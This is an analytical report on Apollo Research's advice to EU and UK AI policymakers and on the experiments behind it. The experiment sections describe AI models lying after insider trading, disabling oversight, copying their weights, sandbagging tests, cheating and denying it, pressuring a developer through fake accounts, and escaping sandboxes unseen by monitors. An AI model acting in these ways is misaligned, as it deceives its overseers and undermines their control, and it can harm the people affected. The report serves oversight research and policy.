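# Apollo Research's advice to European and British AI policymakers, and how much it changed

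## Apollo Research, the governments it advised and how influence is measured

Apollo Research tests advanced AI models for deception. A group of researchers founded it in London in May 2023, and they intended from the start to advise governments too. In Europe it has mainly advised the European Union and the United Kingdom. Its advice to the EU has gone mainly through the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and its advice to the UK mainly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing body. Apollo publishes much of its advice, so it is fairly easy to reconstruct what it asked for. It is harder to tell whether the advice changed anything, because many other organisations were talking to the same officials.

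In its founding announcement Apollo Research (2023) described two lines of technical work: interpretability, which is the study of a model's inner workings, and tests of how models behave. The founders hoped to act as an outside auditor for the leading AI developers. They also planned to work with policymakers, for instance by "providing technical expertise to the drafting of auditing regulations". They had some starter funding, thought they could use another $4–6 million, and ran Apollo as a project of Rethink Priorities, a US charity. (It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in January 2026.)

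Marius Hobbhahn, one of the founders, is its chief executive. A Prospect reporter met him, then aged 27, in a co-working space in Whitechapel (*Can we make AI safe*). Apollo Research (2024) reported in its first-year review that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. Only a few of them worked on policy. Charlotte Stix was head of AI governance by December 2024 and is now chief governance officer. Apollo Research's *Our Mission* lists three governance and policy researchers besides her. This small team has also dealt with officials in Washington, Singapore and the United Nations, so its time for Brussels and London has always been limited.

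### What Apollo tests for, and why it advises governments

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's account of the British institute they then ran, describes several kinds. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick reading of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model by hand. Uplift studies resemble clinical trials. Novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether help from an AI model makes them better at it. Ilott and Leung added that none of this amounts to a government safety certificate.

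Such tests are useful only if a model behaves roughly the same way during them as it will afterwards. Apollo works on cases where a model behaves differently. Its main term is "scheming", meaning that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers or users do not share. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Hobbhahn compared this to a person who knows that his goals differ from yours and may pretend to share them until he has what he wants. Apollo's early papers more often use "deceptive alignment", for a model that appears to share its developers' aims but does not.

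Apollo fears that scheming could lead to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The British government now uses the term too, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes it as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". People could also lose control of a system that malfunctions without scheming, and a scheming model under close watch might do no damage.

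Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) most clearly explains why Apollo took this issue to governments. It describes deception as a "horizontal layer" beneath other risks. If a model can carry out cyberattacks but hides that skill, it will score low when tested for it, and officials will be wrongly reassured. The same applies to tests of biological or chemical knowledge. On this view, even officials who aren't concerned about scheming itself need someone to check for it, because the other test results depend on that check.

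The argument holds only if models can recognise a test and have some reason to underperform on it. When Apollo started, that was more a conjecture than a finding. The argument still gave a small specialist group something to say to officials who were mainly worried about other things.

The same document, dated 21 June 2024, sets out five positions:

- Evaluations alone cannot assure safety, so developers need several layers of defence.
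- Developers should test throughout a model's life, including before they put it to use inside their own company.
- Governments should connect test results to databases of later incidents, so that they can drop tests that fail to predict harm.
- Governments should support outside evaluators, with a code of conduct and eventually certification.
- States should monitor AI capabilities together and share what they learn.

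The fourth would also enlarge the market for Apollo's own services. The list has some value as evidence because it dates from about three months before work began on the EU's detailed rules for these models.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, and classifies them by risk. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) instead covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products.

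Article 51 sets out which models the Act classes as having "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, keeps that threshold, which the Commission can amend as the technology changes.

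Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most to Apollo, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

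These duties are broad. Article 55 does not specify how often a company should test, how much access to give outside testers, or which risks to look for first. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice, and the one for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025. It is voluntary, so a provider can follow it or show compliance in some other way. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. The Commission can approve such a code and give it general validity across the EU. If it finds a code inadequate, it can set common rules instead, as Mondaq's *GPAI* explains. These powers give the voluntary code more weight than it would otherwise have.

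EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. These include the power to demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

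### Britain's taskforce and institute

Britain has no comparable statute. Its government built a testing team first and left legislation for later. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reports that ministers announced a £100 million AI Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to both the Prime Minister and the department's Secretary of State.

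The team badly needed outside help because, when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) names six outside partners, including the testing group ARC Evals and the research institute RAND, but not Apollo. Seven weeks later, Apollo was a partner. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023), of 30 October, describes joint work with Apollo on the risks of "potential loss of human control over AI systems".

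That report also announced that the Taskforce's work would continue in a new AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, around the time of its international AI summit at Bletchley Park. By the institute's first anniversary its staff had evaluated 16 models. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, with the same initials. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put the number of models at over 30, and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a minister's written statement to Parliament in October 2026, put its technical staff at more than 100. It has no legal powers of its own. (The "AI Taskforce" in British announcements from autumn 2026 is a newer body under the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham.)

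### Apollo's late arrival in Brussels

Apollo was a little over six months old when the EU's negotiators settled the Act, which had been under discussion for more than two and a half years. Apollo's published record contains no input to the EU before then. Its two policy papers from autumn 2023, *The UK AI Safety Summit* and *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce*, both address Britain. Its year-by-year history lists the British summit and the Taskforce under 2023 and first mentions the EU AI Office under 2024. The review of May 2024 reports outreach to the AI Office, which the Commission created only in early 2024.

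Apollo most likely played no part in the bargain behind Articles 51 to 56. The gap in the record seems to be somewhat stronger evidence of this than such gaps usually are, because Apollo was seeking donations throughout the period and had good reason to mention any role in such a prominent law. Gaps are usually weak evidence because a phone call or a private meeting may leave no trace.

Recital 110, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, already gives "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" as an example of systemic risk, in the words of the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Apollo's advice is therefore not needed to explain why later EU guidance includes loss of control. Apollo could still have affected how the guidance defines the risk, or the steps it sets out for companies to address it.

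Apollo's main opportunity to influence policy in Brussels was therefore the Act's implementation. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) lists this as a focus for the governance team in the second half of 2024 and reports that Apollo was taking part in the Code of Practice process. This was a real opportunity because Article 55 leaves so much open, though a narrower one than helping to write the law. In Britain, Apollo got involved early, while the government was still assembling its testing team and deciding what to test.

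### Three ways to measure influence

For decades, political scientists have studied how to measure influence, mostly that of business lobbies and campaign groups. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Andreas Dür (2008) treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what is decided. He gives several reasons why it is hard to observe. Groups can work through different channels, such as private meetings or public campaigns. A group that seems to have lost may have prevented a worse outcome by countering an opponent. Groups can also act when the agenda is set, when the decision is made or when officials carry it out, so a researcher who watches only one stage may miss influence at another.

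The most common method is process-tracing, in which a researcher tries to document each step between an adviser's effort and the final decision. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the EU's single market. Cowles pointed to the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. The method lets a researcher weigh rival explanations in detail, but it depends on records that often do not exist. When a step is undocumented, it can look as if the adviser had no effect, so Dür thinks the method tends to understate influence.

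Another approach is to ask the people involved, or informed observers, who had influence. This is simple and covers every channel at once, but it measures reputation. Groups may exaggerate their influence to please members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In work on EU trade policy, Dür and Dirk De Bièvre found that non-governmental organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Apollo's annual reviews end with appeals for money, so it may have a reason to exaggerate its influence in them.

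Preference attainment compares what an adviser asked for with what was decided. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz used a version of it on 15 Commission proposals. In simplified form, if *p* is the position a group wants, *s* the starting position and *o* the outcome, the group's score is

|*p* − *s*| − |*p* − *o*|

A positive score means that the outcome moved towards the group. The method's great advantage is that it should detect influence even if all the lobbying took place in secret. But other causes also affect the outcome, and Dür expects the method to overstate influence.

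Suppose, for example, that a regulator's draft requires companies to keep their test records for two years. A small research group sends a letter asking for five, and the final rule requires five. The score is |5 − 2| − |5 − 5| = 3, the highest possible. But if the regulator's lawyers had settled on five years the week before the letter arrived, to match an older rule on medical devices, the score would still be 3 even though the letter had no effect. If instead an industry lobby had nearly persuaded the regulator to drop the requirement, and the letter prevented this but left the period at two years, the score would be 0.

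Such errors may cancel out in a large study, but they cannot be expected to in a study of one adviser and a handful of decisions. Dür mainly recommends combining methods, because process-tracing and preference attainment tend to err in opposite directions, though he concedes that this leaves open what to conclude when they disagree. For Apollo, the practical approach is to look for matches between its advice and the outcomes, then check whether anything connects the two in each case.

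Saying that an adviser had "influence" can mean that officials heard it, used its work, credited it, or decided differently because of it. Apollo's 2024 policy positions mention meetings with people at the EU AI Office and the British institute, which is evidence that officials heard it. Using its work would mean something more, such as running one of its tests or adopting one of its definitions. Officials credit an adviser when they name it in an official document, as the Taskforce's second report named Apollo. Use and credit often occur separately, since a drafter can borrow a sentence without a footnote, and a list of partners can include people whose comments changed nothing.

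A changed outcome is by far the hardest to show, because it depends on what would have happened without Apollo's advice. Good evidence would be an early draft without the point, a dated submission in which Apollo made it, a later draft that included it in recognisable form, and no sign that anyone else had asked for the same thing. An official's account of why the text changed would help too, if the official had no stake in the answer.

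## Experimental evidence shown to officials

Apollo's case for worrying about deceptive AI was largely theoretical at first. It later rested on three experimental studies: a simulated stock-trading demonstration in 2023, a set of six tests in 2024, and a 2025 study with ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, on whether training can remove deceptive behaviour. In all three, leading models of the time sometimes deceived people without being told to. The studies are much stronger evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens in ordinary use. Newer models also often recognise that they are being tested, which makes such results harder to interpret.

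### The Bletchley Park demonstration

At the British government's AI summit on 1 November 2023, members of the Frontier AI Taskforce demonstrated an experiment that Apollo had designed. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, played a trader at a fictitious investment firm. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, employees told it in messages that the firm was struggling and needed good results. They also gave it a confidential tip about a coming merger and told it that trading on such information was illegal. The model acknowledged that it should not use the tip. After another message about the firm's finances, it concluded that doing nothing seemed riskier than insider trading and made the trade. It later denied having used the tip.

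No one had told the model to trade illegally or to lie. The technical report by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Hobbhahn, *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), also varied conditions including the amount of pressure, the risk of getting caught and the wording of the model's instructions. Apollo Research's simpler public version, *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023), reported that the behaviour occurred "consistently" and that the model "doubles down" under direct questioning, but neither it nor the BBC gave a percentage.

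"Consistently" here means across repeated runs of one scenario. Hobbhahn told the BBC that models wouldn't act this way in most situations, that Apollo had to search for one where they did, and that the deception was "more of an accident" than a plot. By his account, then, GPT-4 was not scheming in Apollo's usual sense, because it had no lasting aim of its own to hide. He also thought the result had not surprised OpenAI.

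In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) wrote that the BBC and Bloomberg had cited the work, as had the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in a statement for a US Senate forum on AI, and Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a speech at Yale Law School, *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, Gensler (2024) asked whether financial firms' safeguards allow for the fact that AI models "may strategically deceive users", and cited the technical report in a footnote. He was giving his own views, not the Commission's.

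More than two years later, *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026), a student note in a US law journal, still called the study "startling" and used it to argue that brokers and investment advisers need insider-trading policies for AI. The head of the SEC had credited Apollo's work, but Manabat noted that the agency had issued no rule on the subject.

No EU institution is on Apollo's list. The British connection is much closer, since the Taskforce itself presented the demonstration, and by May 2024 its successor institute had hired Apollo to help build tests for deceptive abilities. But the summit probably doesn't explain the government's interest, because on 30 October, two days before delegates saw the demonstration, the Taskforce had already announced its work with Apollo on loss of human control. Officials may have seen the experiment privately before the announcement, and it may have helped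 to persuade them, but the published record doesn't settle this.

### In-context scheming

Apollo published its next major result in December 2024, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Alexander Meinke and colleagues. "In-context" means that the model's goal comes from the instructions it receives during the test, not from its training. In most of the six tests, researchers gave a model a goal and a task, and while doing the task the model came across information showing that its developers or users wanted something different. The researchers then looked for covert responses, such as switching off a monitoring system, altering data or underperforming on purpose.

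Five models showed at least one such behaviour: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Rates were often low. According to Apollo's figures in OpenAI's safety report on o1, the model tried to disable the oversight mechanism in 5% of runs of one test, tried to copy what it took to be its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in 2% of another, and manipulated data in 19% of a third. These runs included a strong instruction to pursue the goal, but without that instruction o1 still manipulated data in 13% of runs. Meinke and colleagues found that after acting covertly, o1 kept up the deception in answer to more than 85% of follow-up questions.

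The test of deliberate underperformance bears most directly on Apollo's argument that deception can make other safety tests unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of arithmetic questions correctly when it had reason to do well. Its score fell to 34% after it read that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities, even though no one had asked it to fail.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) summarises the 2024 result as showing that leading models "were capable of scheming in controlled settings", which seems fair. All the models in the study are now well out of date, and later British tests had mixed results. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's note on the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says the institute found that models can sometimes underperform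 on purpose when prompted, but had no evidence at that point of them attempting it spontaneously. Apollo's arithmetic test falls somewhere between prompted and spontaneous underperformance, because the researchers supplied a motive but no instruction.

The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* cites "recent work" on models' tendency to scheme in some situations and proposes a different kind of test. The test measures whether a model has the skills it would need to scheme, which are understanding its own situation and getting round oversight. A model that fails is very likely unable to scheme successfully, even if it is inclined to. The test avoids the difficult question of how a model tends to behave, but it can reassure regulators only while models keep failing it.

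### Training against scheming

The 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested a possible remedy. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models on written principles against covert behaviour, teaching them to reason about these principles before acting. Because scheming is hard to observe directly, the researchers counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios, designed to differ from the training material.

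| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell by a factor of about 30, though neither reached zero. Schoen and colleagues then looked for other explanations of the fall and found that the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when they strengthened this awareness and more common when they suppressed it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement, and the fall in ordinary use could be smaller than the table suggests.

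Later work gives more reason for caution about low rates of visible misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in joint studies with OpenAI, models could come to favour what they believed a grader wanted over what the user had asked for, and did so more as training by reward continued. If so, a falling rate can mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned what graders look for. Apollo raised this question directly in a July 2026 paper.

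### Are the scenarios contrived?

All these experiments are open to the objection that researchers set up situations in which deception was the natural next step. Given a tempting tip, a struggling employer and a convenient chance to lie, a language model may simply be continuing the story. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a broader version of this criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). Most of them were at the British institute, the government body Apollo has advised longest. They compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the earlier researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that people studying scheming risk repeating these mistakes.

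Hobbhahn had conceded part of the point in his BBC interview, where he found it "a little bit soothing" that the trading scenario was hard to find. But he argued that the existence of even one such scenario showed how hard it is to get a model's behaviour right, and that the step from GPT-4 to models whose deception would matter was "not that big". Apollo has since aimed for more varied tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) calls for tests ranging from "simple spot checks to fully realistic scenarios", so that researchers can distinguish patterns that recur across many models from the quirks of one.

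This answer works well if the claim is only that models can deceive without instructions, but poorly if the claim is that they often do. The objection has also weakened for a reason that has little to do with Apollo, which is that government testers have begun to see similar behaviour when they weren't looking for it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five leading models in a British study had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. As at Bletchley, a forbidden act was followed by a denial, but this time without an invented trading firm. AISI described its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor could miss cases. In one test, where a configuration error had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

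In a more serious later case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left its internet access on. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

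Hacking exercises are hardly ordinary use either, so the 9 in 43 figure doesn't show how the model behaves for a typical customer. But these cases make it hard to argue that deception appears only in stories written to produce it. They also change Apollo's position as an adviser, because British officials who wanted a vivid example of a deceptive model used Apollo's in 2023 but had one from their own test logs by 2026.

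### What lawmakers can and cannot infer

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that models deceive people only when instructed to. That may give a legislator sufficient reason to require developers to check for the behaviour. But a single case doesn't show how much harm to expect, since researchers choose their scenarios partly because they are likely to produce the behaviour.

If a model acts covertly in 0.4% of tests and carries out a million tasks a day, it would act covertly 4,000 times a day, but only if ordinary tasks resemble the test scenarios. If just one task in a thousand does, and the rest give the model no reason or opportunity to act covertly, the figure is 4. Either figure could be much too low if the model behaved well in the tests because it recognised them. A reliable estimate would need a sample of real use, which developers have but outside testers mostly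 lack.

Predicting the next model's behaviour is harder still. In 2026 tests, AISI found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted, but some continued sabotage that had already begun. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.7, never did. Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model, did so 7% of the time. An official who had seen only the two Opus results might have concluded that the problem was going away.

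A law usually stays in force for years, while developers may replace a model within months. The Bletchley result would therefore be a poor basis for a numerical limit or for a judgement about any model on sale today, though it can still support a general duty to test for deception.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. It had already complicated the 2025 training study, and in March of that year Apollo Research published a paper on how often Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend). Evaluation awareness causes the same problem as restaurant staff recognising a health inspector. They will keep the kitchen clean that day, and the inspection report will be accurate but not very informative. Apollo Research (2026) argued in a governance paper that May that awareness "undermines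 the evidentiary basis for evaluations". Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness.

Published figures for evaluation awareness measure different things. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own measure is closer to what a regulator needs. Its investigators used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model had treated a situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema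 objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which way the choices changed, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, posted on the forum LessWrong, that gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The experiment then repeated the task with an added sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. At these rates, a regulator who allowed cheating rates of up to 10% would pass Fable 5.2 only when the sentence was included. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a different task that the tester had not designed as a trap. peralice called the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

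Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that treats a contrived scenario as a game might behave worse than it would if the consequences seemed real. Most of the evidence above suggests that awareness makes models look safer, but since the opposite is possible, officials can't correct for it by raising every estimate of danger by a fixed amount.

After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether the reason was improved training or the newer models' awareness of being evaluated. The difference matters for policy because improved training would mean the developer had made progress on the problem, while awareness of the evaluation would mean the test had stopped measuring it.

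An obvious response is to rely less on staged tests and watch models while they work. Developers often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reviews the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that this is getting harder as well. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". (Nix Goldowsky-Dill had worked on evaluation awareness at Apollo before joining the institute. Ideas can also travel between an adviser and a government when staff change jobs, and this leaves little trace in policy documents.)

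凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss whatever the model can work out without writing. 凤凰网 also reports an AISI experiment in which models tried to break out of restricted computing environments while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from the weakest of these environments, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

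The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

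By then Apollo had already announced, in the May 2026 update, that it was moving from evaluations of scheming to what it calls the science of scheming, meaning research on whether and how the behaviour will arise in future systems. Evaluations became its "second priority", because "They cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." The change was partial, since the same update describes evaluation campaigns as "central to the agenda", but Apollo now treats them mainly as a source of hypotheses. It wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail, and it presents both as open questions.

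Apollo's message to lawmakers has changed. In 2023 it showed them a model deceiving its users. Hobbhahn warned in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (September 2026) that the tools for detecting such behaviour were getting worse. Apollo has some commercial interest in this warning, since it now sells monitoring software and wants much deeper access to developers' models than conventional testing gives. But AISI has nothing to sell, and its December findings support the same warning.

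## Documentary evidence from Britain

In October 2023 Apollo, then a small, new organisation, published two short papers that together asked the British government for twelve things. By December 2026 the government had done four of them and parts of five others, but it had already begun or planned much of this work when Apollo asked. It hasn't granted any of the powers that would have needed an Act of Parliament.

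### What Apollo asked for in October 2023

The more ambitious paper, of 11 October, proposed that the Frontier AI Taskforce should eventually become a regulator. Governments often lack the technical knowledge to write rules for AI, Apollo Research argued, and depend heavily on outsiders for it, whereas the Taskforce had both the expertise and the backing of the state. The paper set out five steps:

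- The Taskforce would act as a hub for evaluation work in Britain and abroad.
- It would fund outside researchers, with grants for open-ended research and contracts for narrower questions.
- It would give technical advice that the government had a legal duty to answer. Apollo's model was a similar duty in the Climate Change Act 2008.
- It would review and inspect the riskiest models.
- It would license AI developers, if Britain ever decided to require licences.

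In the same paper, Apollo asked the Taskforce to concentrate on national security and systemic risk. As part of this, Apollo wanted a confidential process through which the Taskforce could stop the publication of strategically sensitive information. It also wanted the Taskforce to plan with the intelligence agencies GCHQ and SIS for incidents such as the illegal spread of a model.

In its paper of 4 October on the Bletchley summit, Apollo Research suggested two expert roundtables, leading to a brief of at most four pages on managing risk from before a model's training through to its release. It also proposed demonstrations of AI risks and a panel on using computing power as a measure of which models need the closest oversight. Apollo warned against relying too heavily on this measure, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. It also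 hoped that governments would commit to exploring shared risk classes, the responsibilities of each company in the AI supply chain, and cooperation on enforcement.

| Request | Outcome by December 2026 | When | Who else wanted it, or what came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub for evaluations | Adopted | 2023 onwards | The Taskforce already had six outside partners in September 2023 |
| Grants and contracts for outside researchers | Adopted | 2024–25 | A British think tank wanted a stronger network of outside experts |
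| Technical advice that ministers must answer | Partly: advice, but no duty to answer | From November 2023 | The duty seems to have been Apollo's own idea |
| Reviews and inspections | Partly: voluntary testing, no right to inspect | By early 2024 | Companies had promised access in June 2023 |
| Licensing of developers | Not adopted | – | Two parliamentary committees sought binding rules in 2026 |
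| Focus on national security | Adopted | Before the paper, and more strongly from February 2025 | The government itself |
| Screening of sensitive publications | No public sign | – | No other known advocate |
| Incident plans with intelligence agencies | Partly: exercises with national security partners | 2025 | Part of the government's wider security work |
| Demonstrations at the summit | Adopted | 1 November 2023 | The Taskforce had its own results to show |
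| Roundtables and a short brief | Partly: a government discussion paper on AI risks | Just before the summit | The government wanted to base the talks on evidence |
| Panel on computing power | No public sign | – | No other known advocate |
| International commitments | Partly: a joint declaration, without enforcement | November 2023 | The summit's purpose was international agreement |

The summit demonstrations are the best evidence that Apollo had some effect in Britain. In its proposal, Apollo put strategic deception first among the extreme risks that delegates should understand. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) then planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, and one of the experiments it showed was Apollo's. Senior delegates saw the demonstrations, which opened the summit, according to the AI Safety Institute.

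It still isn't clear who had the idea. Apollo wrote that it had sent its summit proposals to the Taskforce "a while back", so its private advice may have come well before the published paper. But the Taskforce was a new testing team at an international event hosted by its own government, so it would probably have wanted to show its work anyway.

The national security request is much weaker evidence of influence, although it would score well on preference attainment. Five weeks before Apollo's paper, Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, had already announced an advisory board covering AI research and national security, which the paper praised. The government's emphasis on national security grew in February 2025, when it renamed the institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a Commons committee that the new name reflected risks such as chemical and biological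 weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the aerospace and defence trade body ADS, adds that the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community.

Kyle's examples are all things that people do with AI, and don't include a model deceiving its own developers. The government didn't drop Apollo's subject, though. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a record of parliamentary answers, the minister Baroness Lloyd included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's work that October. The turn towards security also drew criticism. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, AI Now Institute objected to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that advanced models bring security weaknesses of their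 own.

AISI has become a hub of the kind Apollo described. Its *Fourth progress report* records partnerships with its American and Canadian counterparts, and the institute later helped to launch an international network of such bodies. It also became a funder. A government page under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, lists "Systemic AI safety fast grants", and its funding programmes had attracted thousands of proposals by the end of 2025. But the Taskforce was recruiting partners before Apollo published anything on the subject. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, a note on its evidence to MPs, the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience also asked for a stronger network of bodies that could give regulators expertise, and raised the possibility of more anticipatory regulation for extreme risks.

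Testing has a similar history. Several companies promised the Taskforce early access to their models in June 2023, four months before Apollo asked for reviews and inspections, and by early 2024 AISI had begun testing models before their release. Apollo also wanted a legal mandate. The government answered within weeks in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which described a research body that would inform policy and supply technical tools to others. Members of Parliament asked ministers at least three times in 2025 whether the institute would get regulatory or statutory powers, but got no commitment.

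Apollo's most distinctive requests were therefore not adopted. No law obliges ministers to answer AISI's advice, and there is no public sign that the institute can stop anyone from publishing sensitive information, though such a process would be confidential, so its absence from public documents proves little. If Apollo had been steering policy, officials should have adopted some of its unusual ideas as well as its popular ones. The pattern better fits an adviser who mostly proposed what officials already wanted to do, and who could help them do it.

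### A contract, a conference paper and shared software

By May 2024 AISI had contracted Apollo to build evaluations of deceptive capabilities, according to Apollo's first-year review. These evaluations test whether a model can deceive, a narrower question than whether it tends to. The contract is better evidence that Apollo helped AISI than a place on a list of partners, since AISI was paying for work on Apollo's chosen speciality. Apollo had recommended contracts of this kind, for "well-scoped research questions", seven months earlier.

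It is much less clear what AISI did with the evaluations. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the AISI director's summary of the year, describes experiments on detecting deliberate underperformance and a new benchmark for early signs of self-replication. Both subjects are close to Apollo's interests, but Beaumont doesn't credit Apollo with either project, and AISI could easily have come to these subjects without help. By spring 2024 it already employed over 30 technical researchers, about twice Apollo's entire staff.

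Apollo also presented a policy paper at an AISI conference on companies' safety frameworks. *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes the paper's subject as "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For instance, before a model could carry out a whole cyberattack, it would need to be able to find a weakness in a program and write code to exploit it. Apollo proposed sorting these abilities into zones, so that companies could tell AISI and its American counterpart how close a model was to a serious threshold. Governments would get an early warning, and companies wouldn't have to reveal everything about an unreleased model.

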